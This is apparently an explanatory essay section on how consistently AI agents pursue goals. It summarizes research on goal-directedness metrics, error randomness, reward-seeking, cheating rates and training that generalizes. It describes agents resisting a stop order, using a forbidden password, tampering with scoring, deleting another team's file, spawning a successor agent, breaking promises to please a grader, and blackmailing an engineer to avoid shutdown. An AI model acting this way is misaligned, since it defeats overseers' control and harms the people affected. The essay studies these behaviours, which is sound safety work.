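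It also matters whether the rule is absolute or a preference the agent weighs against others. Suppose the agent values a successful release at 10 points and subtracts a fixed penalty for using the password. Asking the administrator is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points and using the password is worth 9.5 minus the penalty, so the agent will ask if the penalty is above 2.5. If the administrator is away and the agent's own machine is too small, the best honest option is to wait, which is worth 3, and the penalty has to be above 6.5. In that same situation, if the release is worth 100 points, the penalty has to be above 65. A preference for acting with integrity that is strong enough on an ordinary day may therefore be too weak when the stakes are high and the better honest options are unavailable.

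Suppose that at noon the administrator cancels the release and tells the agent to stop. The local planner will probably stop if its goal came from the request, since the request has been withdrawn. The constrained planner will stop if its rules cover such orders, but if it only has a rule about passwords, it might carry on with the build on its own machine. Whether the unrestricted planner stops depends on its goal. If its goal is to have the new version out by evening whatever anyone says, obeying gives it no chance of success, so even a 20% chance of finishing before anyone notices is better. If its goal is to deliver whatever release the company currently wants, the order changes its target and it has no reason to resist.

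| What follows | Local planner | Planner with constraints | Unrestricted planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a way round the broken server | Yes, if a familiar tactic works | Yes, if an allowed option works | Yes, if any option works |
| Uses the password | Only if this is one of its tactics | Only through a loophole or a weak penalty | Yes |
| Resists the order to stop | Only if it has learned to | Only if its rules don't cover such orders | Yes, if it wants the release regardless of the company's wishes |
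| Pursues the same outcome next week | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |

The last row matters because an agent that wants only this release has no use for its account after Friday, while one that wants the program to stay in use for years has a reason to protect its account, gain access to more servers and prevent anyone from changing its goals. A deadline doesn't remove the risk completely, though. A reader of *Two Tales of AI Takeover* pointed out that an agent with a short-lived goal could launch a second agent to help it. The second agent might have a goal with no deadline and could keep running after the first had finished.

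## How consistently AI agents pursue an outcome

An agent that wants to release software, in the behaviourist sense, may give up after one failed build or try every option it has. Its success rate doesn't show how hard it tried, because success also depends on skill. To measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal, experimenters also have to estimate what it could have achieved.

### Effort measured apart from ability

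Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. (Psychologists use the word differently, for behaviour that responds to devaluation.) They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A model can reach the full value of 1 on a task it does badly, as long as it does as well as its abilities allow.

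To estimate R*, the result a model should achieve given its skills, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the models on each part alone. In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, each measurement has a random error of about 10%, and the model can measure as often as it likes. A separate test only asked the model to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues added the errors from that test to the true heights in 10,000 simulations to work out how tall a tower the model should manage. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's measuring skill should give 17, and its real towers average 16.5, then its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

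In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with a fifth of their actions going wrong at random. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, far too close to tell the blocks apart. Even for two blocks with true heights of 9.5 and 10 centimetres, single readings give the wrong order 36% of the time, and averaging nine readings of each would reduce this to 14%.

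The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. When the experimenters led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task. The ranking of the models also stayed roughly the same across tasks, and it mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

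A model may also stop measuring because it has another goal. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model might measure once because it weighs the height of the tower against the length of its answer, or because it has a stored habit of measuring once. A model with a habit of measuring ten times would score highly without weighing anything. The score therefore shows how much of its ability a model applies, but not how it chooses its actions. The experiment also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to agents that developers have since trained to work through long tasks.

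### Random failures and systematic ones

An agent can fail in the same way every time or differently every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study whether capable models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no goal consistently. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

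Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no pattern.

In SWE-bench, one of their benchmarks, agents repair faults in real software, and a set of tests checks each repair. Suppose there are ten tests, and one agent always fails the same test and passes the other nine. Its error is 0.1, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another agent fails each test on a random tenth of its runs. Its error is also 0.1, but bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

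Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, failures became more random as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked about its own disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more random.

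The effect of model size was mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions but about as random, or more so, on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers ended up closer to that point, but their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), apparently because they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

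Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the wanting that Soares expects to come with skill at long tasks may be less steady than the word "wanting" implies. But error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while an agent becomes more reliable. With the scoring used for software repairs, an agent that passes a test with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. If the agent improves from passing each test half the time to passing it nine times in ten, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This could explain part of a rise in error-incoherence with model size, but not the difference between longer and shorter runs, which had similar scores.

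A model may also reason for longer on a run because it is unsure or because something has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause the randomness by itself.

Random results are also weak evidence about goals. A planner with one fixed goal may reach it on some runs and not on others, because it samples different plans. The cactus from the previous section grows its spines very consistently without pursuing anything. The type of task matters too, since a multiple-choice science question offers few opportunities to pursue a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they worry that systematic errors would dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. An agent's goal may also change gradually during a long task.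 Arike, Donoway and colleagues call this "goal drift" in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*.

Randomness builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. Averaging the answers from several runs reduces variance in proportion to the number of runs. An agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and start again, but it can replan. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result unless the agent fixes it. An agent that never notices its errors succeeds 37% of the time, while one that fixes nine in ten succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that reliably finishes long tasks must have some way of correcting itself, so its remaining failures could be less random than those of the models in this study.

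### What a model believes its grader wants

Even a perfectly consistent agent may pursue something its developers did not intend. During training, a program usually called a *grader* scores the model's work. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader will behave the same way. Success is therefore weak evidence of good aims, a point that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also makes.

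In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed. They produced thousands of artificial articles, papers and memos saying that the grader prefers one harmless coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed a model acting on them. Suppose the grader prefers single quotation marks in the first copy's documents and double quotation marks in the second's. If the first copy uses single marks in 70% of its programs and the second does so in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

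*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of a single training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Training therefore hadn't simply made the model more responsive to every authority in its documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main programming tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

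In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. This time the documents described conflicting preferences about honesty and finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
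| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Whether it treated the promise as binding depended largely on what it believed would earn reward.

This resembles the devaluation test on rats. The experimenters changed which action the model expected to earn reward, without letting it practise under the new conditions, and the late version changed its behaviour. A fixed response to the task would not have changed. But the model could have learned the general rule "do what the grader prefers" and applied it without comparing courses of action, much as a robot can read a new destination from a parcel. In one run the researchers selected, the model predicted in its written reasoning that an honest report would fail the grader's tests, then broke its promise. If that reasoning controlled its action, the model engaged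 in consequentialist cognition, at least in that run.

The trend could have other causes. Later versions might remember the documents better or reason for longer, although the researchers found neither explanation sufficient. Training on artificial documents may also change more than one belief. The result comes from one run of one model, and the attempt with Olmo 3 didn't reproduce it. The test also can't show why a model sides with its grader. The model could value reward for its own sake, or seek approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

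Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where they learned to cheat. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points on one coding style. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so gpt-oss-120b at least seems to have learned something more general than a few specific cheats.

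### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent told to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

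| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

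These models differ in ability as well as training, so the table can't show whether equally good planners cheat at different rates. Comparing the same model under different conditions is more informative. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating would count as failure. The instructions presumably didn't change the models' planning ability, so large differences in cheating don't require differences in ability. A change in beliefs likewise raised the late version of o3's rate of promise-breaking from 9% to 87%.

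An agent's skill at getting round a broken server therefore doesn't determine whether it will get round a rule. That depends partly on its instructions and on what its training rewarded, as with the constrained and unrestricted planners in the previous section. But instructions don't reliably prevent cheating. Eight of the models in Kouremetis's study passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more when told not to.

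A low cheating rate can also have less reassuring explanations. An agent that can finish its tasks honestly has less reason to cheat, but may do so on tasks that are too hard for it. A weak agent may fail to find a shortcut. Cheating may also be a stored response, such as a habit of skipping difficult tests. Experimenters could separate these explanations by measuring how often each agent succeeds honestly and how often it finds the shortcut when the rules allow it.

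An average over scenarios also doesn't show which obstacles an agent respects. A rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A rate of 8% could come from an agent that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Someone who needs to know whether an agent will accept an administrator's refusal has to look at the scenarios that include one. The rates may also miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds.

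### What carries over from training

Developers can train an agent to respect a particular obstacle, but they can't list every obstacle it will meet. An earlier Anthropic study found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this in older Claude models. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the models' results on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised much further, even though the models weren't facing the dilemmas themselves. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

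Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the study, reports that training on examples of good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. Training on three million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test.

Training on the test cases seems to have produced something like a stored response, which worked in familiar-looking situations. The models that learned reasons may instead have used them to evaluate their options in new situations. Or they may have stored a broader habit, such as writing about ethics before acting, which would also give them more compute for each decision. The advice probably covered a wider range of situations than the test cases did, and varied training can favour general strategies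 with or without reasons. The extra length of the responses might explain the drop from 15% to 3%, but variety doesn't, because the responses were otherwise the same.

The comparison by Kutasov and colleagues shows only that some training methods generalize further than others. A method can do much better than the alternatives and still fail to generalize to many situations, including some that no audit has tested.

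Researchers could test whether an agent applies a reason or a stored ban by changing the fact the reason depends on. Suppose developers train the software agent not to run builds on another team's server, and explain that the team hasn't agreed to it. If the team then agrees, an agent that applies the reason will use the server, while one with a stored ban will still refuse. Researchers could also test the loophole from the previous section, in which a second agent runs the build, because the reason rules this out but the ban may not. An agent that chooses correctly in both cases might still be following a stored rule, "check whether the owner has agreed", which for this obstacle would protect the other team just as well.
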